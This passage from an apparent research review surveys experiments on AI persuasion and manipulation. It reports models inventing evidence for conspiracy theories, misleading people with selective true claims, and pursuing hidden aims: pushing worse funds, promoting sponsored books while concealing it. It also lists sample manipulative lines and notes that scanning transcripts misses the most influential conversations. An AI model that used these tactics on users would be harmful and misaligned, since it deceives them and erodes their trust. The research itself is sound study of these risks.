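The researchers also had a language model check 466,769 of the models' claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Accuracy fell under most of the conditions that made models more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to give facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Its overall accuracy was about 12.5 points lower than the older version's. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of claims inaccurate.

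The false claims may not have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict how persuasive a model was once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that a model that needs many facts runs out of reliable ones and starts to use weaker material.

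### Against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with competitive debaters and professional persuaders. Participants exchanged typed messages with a partner without knowing whether it was a human or an AI. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and were paid for time spent researching them.

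| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

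The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. Under the limits, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. So the AI seems to have won mainly by saying more, and there is little sign that its wording was irresistible.

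Participants were poor at judging whether claims were accurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up".

The researchers then tested whether people would give up money. Participants could keep a £1 bonus or donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Others talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more.

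Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which may not be a real effect. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' effect was detectable.

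The contest suited the AI in some ways. The human persuaders were writing to strangers, couldn't paste in prepared text, and couldn't use their voices or faces, as a canvasser may need to. Participants were also paid to pay attention. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is the harder part outside an experiment. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion, including what a campaign pays to reach people, costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against about $100 for traditional methods, so it is cheaper, but not dramatically. An assistant that people already consult every day doesn't need to win their attention.

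### Into a conspiracy theory and out again

If people can't tell true claims from false ones as they read, a model might talk them into a falsehood as easily as out of one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

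One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o agreed and supplied invented evidence, the participant was 99% sure.

The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The figures are average changes in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and instructions | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
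| Safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard model, free to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard model, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The experiment had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues relied instead on earlier experiments, in which conversations about unrelated topics hardly changed belief in conspiracy theories. Because participants were randomly assigned to hear one side or the other, the difference between the two columns is valid even without a control group.

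OpenAI's safeguards had almost no effect here, while a few sentences about accuracy reduced the model's ability to promote a theory by about two thirds. Part of this reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often arguing against it instead as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. The sentences about accuracy barely affected the model's ability to argue against a theory.

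When the model did argue for the theory, its effect on belief was 64% of the standard model's, although only about 6% of its supporting claims were false. It misled people mostly with true statements, which psychologists call paltering. For example, a model can truthfully say that some governments have run secret experiments on their citizens, but leave out the evidence against the particular plot being discussed. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

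After the conversation, everyone who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI might have misled them, and a second model then rebutted the first model's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the conversation. The participant who had been 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%. This is encouraging, but these participants got a correction within minutes and were told that the earlier evidence might be fabricated, both of which are rare when a chatbot misleads someone at home.

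In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, which lowered belief by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, though three of the four hadn't. When promoting a theory, Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini (41%, against 82% and 89%) and was at least as persuasive, which is further evidence that lying more doesn't make a model more persuasive.

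Participants in the first experiment rated the promoting model's misleading arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking model's arguments, and the promoting model also raised their trust in AI more.

### Does it help to know the person?

Experiments conflict on whether AI is most persuasive when it tailors its arguments to the individual, as many people expect. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers compared the tailored messages with.

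Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent had personal information about the participant, such as age, gender, education and politics. With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81% compared with a human who lacked it. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the information, because the debater also differed. The article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim after finding a calculation error. The difference could be due to chance (*P* = 0.07), and they now say they can't conclude from it that personalization helped.

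*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a similar case in research on elections. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments in which every participant got personalized answers, and a later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, they added a group without personalization and found no significant difference.

Other experiments compare a message that fits the reader with one that fits somebody else. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political advertisements matched to people's personalities were more persuasive than mismatched ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that charity appeals written for the wrong kind of person raised less than generic appeals in both studies, while correctly personalized appeals raised more than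 generic ones in only one. Some of the apparent benefit of tailoring in matched-versus-mismatched comparisons may therefore come from mismatched messages doing worse than generic ones.

Personalized messages are usually only slightly more persuasive than generic ones, if at all. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no reliable difference between the two. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no reliable difference, and no clear advantage for interactive messages. The British experiments with 76,977 people found an advantage for conversation and a gain of 0.4 points from personalization, which a smaller experiment would almost certainly miss.

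The kind of information used for tailoring may also matter. Teeny and Matz objected that age and party are too crude, and that tailoring needs richer psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that campaigns actually have this crude information. They added that they had measured attitude change directly in a large randomized experiment, unlike several of the studies cited against them.

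I find the most useful explanation in Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*. When GPT-4 tailored a smartwatch advertisement to people open to new experiences, it called the watch a "timepiece of art" instead of describing what it does. The version for more traditional people mentioned health data, calls and payments, which are the reasons most people buy a smartwatch. When Xu and colleagues fixed the main features in the prompt and let only the style vary, people did prefer the messages that matched their personalities. People rated two messages against each other, so the ratings don't show how far anyone's opinion moved.

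Presentation can affect persuasion even when the arguments stay the same. Yazan and colleagues told 407 people about a fictional flood barrier and had an assistant argue against the experts' recommended budget, using the same arguments for everyone. The plain version persuaded people most. Adding explanations based on their job or hobby made it less persuasive, and so did adding praise and emojis, but the version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. In the tailored version, the assistant said it was explaining things "based on your background", which may have seemed like a sales technique.

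These experiments gave a model only a few survey answers or a paragraph about someone's opinion, far less than a long-used assistant has. A small average gain from knowing people's age and politics is therefore weak evidence of what an assistant could do with two years of Dana's messages.

### Opinions, actions and values

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can get people to act, which is different from changing their opinions. Models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. Talking to the model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

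Instructing the model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the techniques raised them by 23.7. Across conditions, the researchers found no correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing, but with only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate one. Still, the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among those who didn't, so a model can change what people do while leaving their beliefs nearly as they were.

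Beliefs can also change without a matching change in public behaviour. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it had little effect on posting, although private beliefs moved about as far in both directions, so people seem more cautious about what they say in public than about what they believe.

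| Experiments | Belief or opinion | Behaviour | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 issues | Agreement with policies | None | One month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert persuaders | Agreement with policies | Donating from a £1 bonus | 5 to 10 months for opinions, 4.5 for donations |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Support for a petition and its sponsor | Signing and donating | After the conversation |
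| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | None, only stated willingness to share a post | After the correction |
| Salvi and colleagues | Agreement with a debate proposition | None | After the debate |
| Yazan and colleagues | Confidence in the experts | A decision about a fictional budget | After the conversation |

None of these experiments measured lasting values. Costello and colleagues came closest to finding a broader change. In their first experiment, when the model argued for or against one conspiracy theory, participants' belief in others that the conversation never mentioned also changed. That suggests some shift in general outlook, but they measured it the same day, and suspicion of governments is a belief about the world rather than a principle for judging it.

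### Facts that inform and facts that mislead

When a model persuades people by giving them facts, whether its influence is acceptable depends on whether the facts are true, whether the model chose them fairly, and whether people can weigh as many as 37 of them in 15 minutes.

Suppose two assistants each raise Dana's wish to take the job from 50 to 60. One gives her five relevant facts, including her father's two falls. The other makes thirty claims, four of them false, and leaves out the falls. An experiment would record a 10-point increase for both. The second assistant has deceived her if it knew the four claims were false. Omitting the falls resembles Breakey's rational manipulation, except that his persuader believes the conclusion, while the models in these experiments argued whichever side they were assigned.

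A very large effect isn't a sign of unacceptable influence either. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

A more informative test is whether the effect lasts after someone corrects the record. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants on both sides had a second conversation with a model that rebutted any false claims from the first. Belief in the theories fell back among people who had heard the case for them, while those who had heard the case against them kept their new doubts. The correcting model may have added arguments of its own, so these results may not be due to the corrections alone. Rebutting false claims also doesn't supply the true ones that the persuader left out. In Dana's case, someone would have to tell her about the falls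 and ask her again whether she wants the job.

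## Experiments in which the model's aim is hidden

In most of the opinion experiments, participants could tell within a reply or two which side the model was on. People who ask an assistant for advice don't expect it to have a side. Suppose a man asks an assistant "Should I start investing?" and the company behind it has instructed it to get customers to invest as much as possible, whatever the risk. He will probably take the reply as an honest answer, so he has little reason to discount it. Researchers study conversations like this by giving a model an aim that participants learn about only afterwards.

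### A goal, with and without instructions to manipulate

The largest set of such experiments comes from Google DeepMind. Akbulut and colleagues ran their nine studies in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy or which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers then put them into one of three groups of roughly equal size:

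- The card group turned over cards with arguments that favoured one option, and didn't talk to an AI.
- The goal-only group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one option. Its instructions told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- The manipulation group talked to the same model, which had a covert goal and an instruction to use specific manipulative techniques.

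The researchers call these techniques cues and chose eight from El-Sayed and colleagues' catalogue. The examples show how each might sound if an assistant secretly wanted Dana to turn down the job.

| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "After everything he gave up for you?" |
| Appeal to fear | "Imagine getting that phone call at three in the morning." |
| Othering and maligning | "The people at that firm are the sort who forget their parents." |
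| Doubt about one's environment | "His clinic will say he's fine. You can't trust what clinics say." |
| Doubt about one's perception | "You thought he sounded cheerful, but you often misread him." |
| False promise | "If you stay, a better offer will definitely come by spring." |
| Pressure to conform | "Nearly every daughter in your position stays." |
| False urgency or scarcity | "You have to decide within the hour." |

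After the conversation, participants gave their opinion again. Those who started on the opposite side of 50 from the model counted as having flipped if they ended on its side. Those who started at 50 or on the model's side counted if their belief grew stronger.

Participants then had two chances to act on their opinion, one of which would cost them money. In the American policy study, for example, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus. In the finance studies, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a small bonus on the portfolio they had chosen. In the health studies, they could ask for a consultation and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements.

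The results are odds ratios. If 40 out of 100 people in the card group flip, the odds of flipping are 40 to 60. If 50 out of 100 people who talked to the model flip, the odds are 50 to 50, and the odds ratio is 1.5. Because the cards were slanted too, a ratio of 1 would mean that the model moved as many people as the cards did, not that it had no influence. The table shows where the groups differed reliably, with the three countries combined.

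| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger belief | Both AI groups above the card group | Manipulation highest, then goal-only, then cards | Goal-only below the card group |
| Flipped belief | Both AI groups above the card group | Both AI groups above the card group | Manipulation above the other two |
| Petition or consultation | Both AI groups above the card group | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
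| Money | No reliable difference | Both AI groups above the card group | No reliable difference |

The model often did better than the cards, but instructing it to manipulate rarely helped. The researchers report that this instruction had a clear advantage over giving the goal alone in only two of the twelve comparisons.

### Why more cues did not mean more effect

A language model searched the public policy conversations for the eight cues and found at least one in 30.3% of the tested model's replies in the manipulation group. The figure was 8.8% in the goal-only group, where the tested model had no instruction to manipulate. People in the two groups still changed their beliefs and signed petitions on public policy at about the same rate.

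Appeals to guilt or fear may put people off. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it made such appeals, and more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where it maligned other people or raised doubts about the participant's environment. These are only correlations, and causation could run the other way. A model might appeal to fear because the person is already resisting, in which case fear would look ineffective even if it helped a little.

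The goal alone may also account for most of the effect. Models that argue openly persuade people mainly by giving them many facts, and the goal-only model was free to do the same.

The model could also choose which facts to give. Leaving out inconvenient information is not one of the eight cues, so a reply could make a one-sided case and hide the reason for it without showing any of them. The 8.8% is best read as the frequency of certain kinds of sentence, and is weak evidence of how often the model misled people by omission, as in Breakey's rational manipulation.

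The results also varied with the subject and the country. The model had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, where participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The health cards, which the researchers presented as focus group reviews, were also unusually persuasive, so they were harder to beat. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. So a developer that tested a model only on British people discussing their savings would learn little about its effect on Indians asking about sleep.

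### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Sahand Sabour and colleagues found much the same in 2025, in an experiment in which 233 people discussed a financial or an emotional decision with an assistant. One version of the assistant tried to help, a second had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same aim and a set of psychological strategies for achieving it. In the financial decisions, 36% of people who talked to the helpful assistant shifted towards harmful options, compared with 62% for the hidden aim and 60% for the aim with strategies. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 13%, 42% and 42%. The strategies again made no noticeable difference in either kind of decision.

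*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of aims. Its 1,035 British and American participants each picked a question they might really ask, such as whether to start investing or how to deal with loneliness. They then exchanged at least five messages with GPT-4o, which had no hidden incentive, a harmful one or a "prosocial" one. The harmful incentives were to make people depend on the assistant, overwork, share private data, spend more or adopt the designer's view of the world. The prosocial incentives were to encourage the opposite, such as rest or cheaper products. In half of the conditions, the model also had information about the participant's background, personality and values.

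The prosocial versions reflect the researchers' view, which Noggle shares, that whether an influence is manipulative is a separate question from whether it is wrong.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether existing methods for detecting manipulation could identify the conversations that changed people's beliefs most. The size of the change had a correlation of only 0.14 with a rating of how persuasive the model was, and close to zero with a check for whether the model had used any unethical strategy. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but they consistently underestimated its size. So a company that scanned its transcripts for manipulative language could easily miss the conversations that influenced people most.

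### Assistants that promote a product

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose a free ebook from a real catalogue. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

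| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that showed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with an instruction to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

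People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the order of the list had little effect compared with the large effect of what the model said about the books. Telling the model to be subtle made it less persuasive, but it still roughly doubled the sponsored share, and the promotion was much harder to notice. A company worried about its reputation might therefore prefer the subtle version.

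It is hard to say that these readers had worse outcomes. The sponsored books were no worse on average, and people in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. When the researchers revealed the promotion, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points in the groups where the model had tried to persuade them. But their willingness to keep the book may also have been a result of the persuasion.

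An experiment on savings plans has a clearer standard for judging people's choices. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For any given contribution, one fund paid more however the index moved, so tastes and attitudes to risk couldn't justify choosing the other. A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini promoted one fund, chosen at random, under instructions never to admit it was doing so.

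Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment with about 3,700 people. Of those without advice, 64% chose the better of two funds. The share was 87% among those whose chatbot promoted the better fund and 34% among those whose chatbot promoted the worse one. The chatbot concealed its aim in both cases, but it left the first group better off and the second worse off. Human advisers working on commission did less damage when they promoted the worse fund, as 49% of investors still chose the better one.

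Real choices often have no provably better option. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three drug company stocks, all defensible investments, then discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had fixed in advance. For half of the participants, the AI framed the same evidence to suit their circumstances and values. This framing raised the share who changed their ranking from 35% to 59%, and roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking. Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality made no reliable difference.

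Personalization had a larger effect here than in most of the political experiments. The true effect could be much smaller, since plausible odds ratios run from 1.2 to 3.4, but it makes sense that values would matter more when people decide what to do with their own money than when they argue about policy. Participants who got the tailored arguments said they felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as more correct, likeable or trustworthy. The assistant used people's values to change their choices, but the researchers did not test whether it also changed those values.

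### Writing assistants with a slant

An assistant can also influence people while helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. Their posts leaned towards that answer, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

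Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later repeated this on other social issues with 2,582 people. Most participants noticed neither the slant nor its effect on them. The arguments in the suggestions didn't fully account for the shift, so the act of writing may have contributed, since a person who accepts half a sentence and finishes it herself has partly made the argument.

If Dana asked for help with an email to the firm and the assistant kept completing "I'm writing to" with "let you know that I can't accept", it would be nudging her rather than arguing with her. She could delete the words, but she would have read her own refusal before deciding whether to refuse.

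### Eight weeks of quiet argument

These experiments all put people in a conversation about the thing the model was meant to change, and most measured the effect straight afterwards. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), people instead used a chatbot for their own purposes. The study assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

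Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single conversation in which the model argued openly moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. This is the best evidence so far against the fear that an assistant could covertly reverse its users' political views in a couple of months. The researchers conclude that ordinary experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to listen to an argument.

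But this could be either because hidden argument is weak or because people seldom talk to a chatbot about economic policy, which would give it few chances to argue. The experiments with books and funds suggest that hidden influence isn't weak when someone asks about the subject.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that a model's influence depended largely on its instructions. Models told to argue for a side changed people's attitudes, while models that merely discussed the topic, with whatever political leaning they had, produced no measurable change. This is reassuring about accidental political bias, but in the experiment on dilemmas like Dana's, models told to stay neutral did briefly shift how much weight people gave to personal aims.

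The eight-week experiment measured an opinion about one policy, so its result may not apply to personal values. A value such as putting family first bears on questions about jobs, holidays, money and whether to call home on Sunday, so an assistant aiming to change it would have far more opportunities to do so. But Dana has lived by her values for decades, and they may be much harder to change than her opinion of a tax.

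Eight weeks is also short compared with the years that people may spend with one assistant. If the same small shift recurred every eight weeks, it would total 0.44 standard deviations after two years, more than the open conversation produced. But the shift might equally fade or stop growing. No experiment described here gave an assistant a hidden aim and then measured people's values months later.

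### Does it help to tell people?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such disclosure makes people harder to persuade. Their 1,500 British participants discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and not reveal that goal. Some saw a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated. Others saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to conceal its purpose.

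The label alone made no difference, probably because 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Seeing the instructions halved the effect. The table lists these results alongside other tests of disclosure.

| Experiment | What people learned | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | That the chatbot is an AI | 12.6-point shift | 13.1-point shift |
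| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | That it is an AI, its aim and its instructions | 12.6-point shift | 6.3-point shift |
| Salvi and colleagues | Which books are sponsored | 61% chose one | 56% chose one |
| Greubel and colleagues | That the bank gains from their choice | 34% chose the better fund | 35% chose the better fund |
| Smith and colleagues | The tactic and incentive behind each reply | 15.3-point shift | 3.3-point shift |

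*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction. The researchers built DISARM, a chat window that comments on the conversation as it happens. After the assistant's third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot may be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marks any reply that applies emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking the tag highlights the manipulative words and shows the name of the tactic and the hidden incentive it may serve. A summary shows how many replies have used a tactic so far.

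In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim, and about half of them had DISARM. Those with DISARM moved 78% less towards the assistant's position than those without it. They also thought the assistant less ethical and its advice more biased, though their intention to follow the advice fell by less than their opinion of the assistant's ethics or motives. They challenged its motives in under 5% of their messages, argued with its claims in 28%, and carried on without resisting in 40%.

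In DISARM, the assistant planned each reply before writing it, and the tags came from that plan, so they reflected the tactic the assistant had chosen. A real warning system would lack this advantage, because someone using a dishonest company's chatbot could not expect the company to supply the plan. When the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two people agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs.

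All of the assistants in the experiment were manipulative, so nobody knows whether the tags made people more discerning or just more suspicious. Smith and colleagues would need to put false tags on an honest assistant to find out. In a related and somewhat concerning experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, after telling some of them that it was biased against their party. The warning reduced ChatGPT's effect on their beliefs by 28%. It made people less receptive to accurate information, but it would presumably have looked like a success if the researchers had measured only how far beliefs moved.

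It is harder to explain why disclosure failed for the funds and the books. The investors learned that the bank had an interest in their choice, but this didn't help them compare the fees, and more than a third had got the answer wrong without any advice. The readers knew exactly which books were sponsored, but most probably had no strong preference among books they had never heard of. Perhaps disclosure works when people already have a judgment of their own, as they often do about politics, and does little when they come to the assistant because they have none. Warnings given before or after writing didn't protect the people who used slanted writing assistants either.

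If that is right, telling users about a commercial interest is a poor substitute for removing it. Greubel and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. In a University of Bayreuth press release (2026), Herweg argues that providers should have to align their advice with customers' interests and submit to monitoring and audits. Disclosing the assistant's instructions would still help auditors, who can compare them with what the assistant does.

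### Tests without human subjects

Experiments on people are slow, and researchers can't ethically let a model seriously harm someone to see whether it would. Benchmarks avoid both problems by giving models a fixed set of prompts and grading the replies. DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, has 660 prompts that test for six kinds of behaviour: favouring the developer's brand, trying to keep users talking, sycophancy, posing as human, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", such as changing the meaning of a text while claiming only to rephrase it. The models they tested showed one of these behaviours in 48% of the conversations. Those models are now old, but a developer can run the same prompts on each new version and quickly see whether the behaviours have become more common.

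A benchmark of this kind can show how often a model attempts manipulation, but not whether the attempts would work on people. Akbulut and colleagues therefore consider benchmarks insufficient, since manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind. A low score is still desirable, because even a failed attempt is a process harm.

Single-prompt tests also miss tactics that take several messages to develop. Some newer benchmarks use language models to play the user in longer conversations, but simulated users may behave differently from real ones. In the Google DeepMind study, Gemini used manipulative cues more often with simulated participants than with human ones, and the researchers think this is because the two groups interact with the model differently.

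A grader may find nothing manipulative in a slanted recommendation, so detecting a hidden aim requires a different test. The fund experiment suggests one. Evidence Investor reports that GPT-5 mini picked the better fund in 99% of 1,000 trial runs when asked neutrally. A tester could repeat the question with the company's instructions in place and count how often the answer changes. If the assistant then starts recommending the worse fund, the instructions are responsible, however courteous and factual its replies are. The test requires no human subjects, but the tester needs access to the company's instructions.

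## Evidence from real conversations and deployed products

In experiments, researchers decide what people discuss and what the model tries to achieve. In ordinary use, people bring their own problems, and the assistant often has no hidden aim. It can still influence them badly by agreeing too readily or by making decisions for them they would have made differently.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, Claude's developer.

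### Three distortions

Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest:

- **Reality distortion.** An assistant leads the person to believe that the land is degraded scrub, when it is a forest with endangered species.
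- **Value judgment distortion.** The person knows the facts and thinks the forest matters, but the conversation presses them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first.
- **Action distortion.** The person knows the facts and still wants to protect the forest, but is short of time and asks an AI to write a public comment. The comment doesn't express their position.

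An assistant could equally cause the first two distortions by pressing someone who favours the development into opposing it. Under the framework, people should judge and act by their own values, and it doesn't specify which values are good.

A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never abuses it.

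In the forest example for the second category, the assistant presses its view on someone, but the rating for value judgments mainly measures how far users hand their moral judgments over to the assistant. Someone who regularly asks "Am I a good person?" and accepts the answer gets a moderate rating, whether or not they would have reached the same answer alone.

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. Authority projection means treating the assistant's judgment as better than one's own. Attachment is a strong emotional bond with the assistant, and reliance means needing it to get through daily life. Vulnerability covers circumstances such as a mental health crisis, bereavement or isolation.

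### How the conversations were rated

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining conversations, roughly 110,000, from "none" to "severe" on all seven scales. The researchers read machine-written summaries of groups of similar conversations rather than the users' messages.

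To check the ratings, a person rated 50 separate conversations on the same scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

Anthropic published these approximate rates in its summary of the study.

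| Scale | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
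| Authority projection | The user submits to the assistant completely | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Attachment | The user has no sense of self without it | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user can't get through the day without it | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

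Severe cases are rare, but at Claude's rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

I trust the order of magnitude more than the exact rates. If Opus wrongly rated reality distortion as severe in one conversation in 2,600, half of the reported severe cases would be mistakes. A check on 50 conversations couldn't detect an error rate that low. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating their figures as precise.

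### Where the distortions occur

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion. The figure was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor measure of the risk to someone asking whether to leave a partner.

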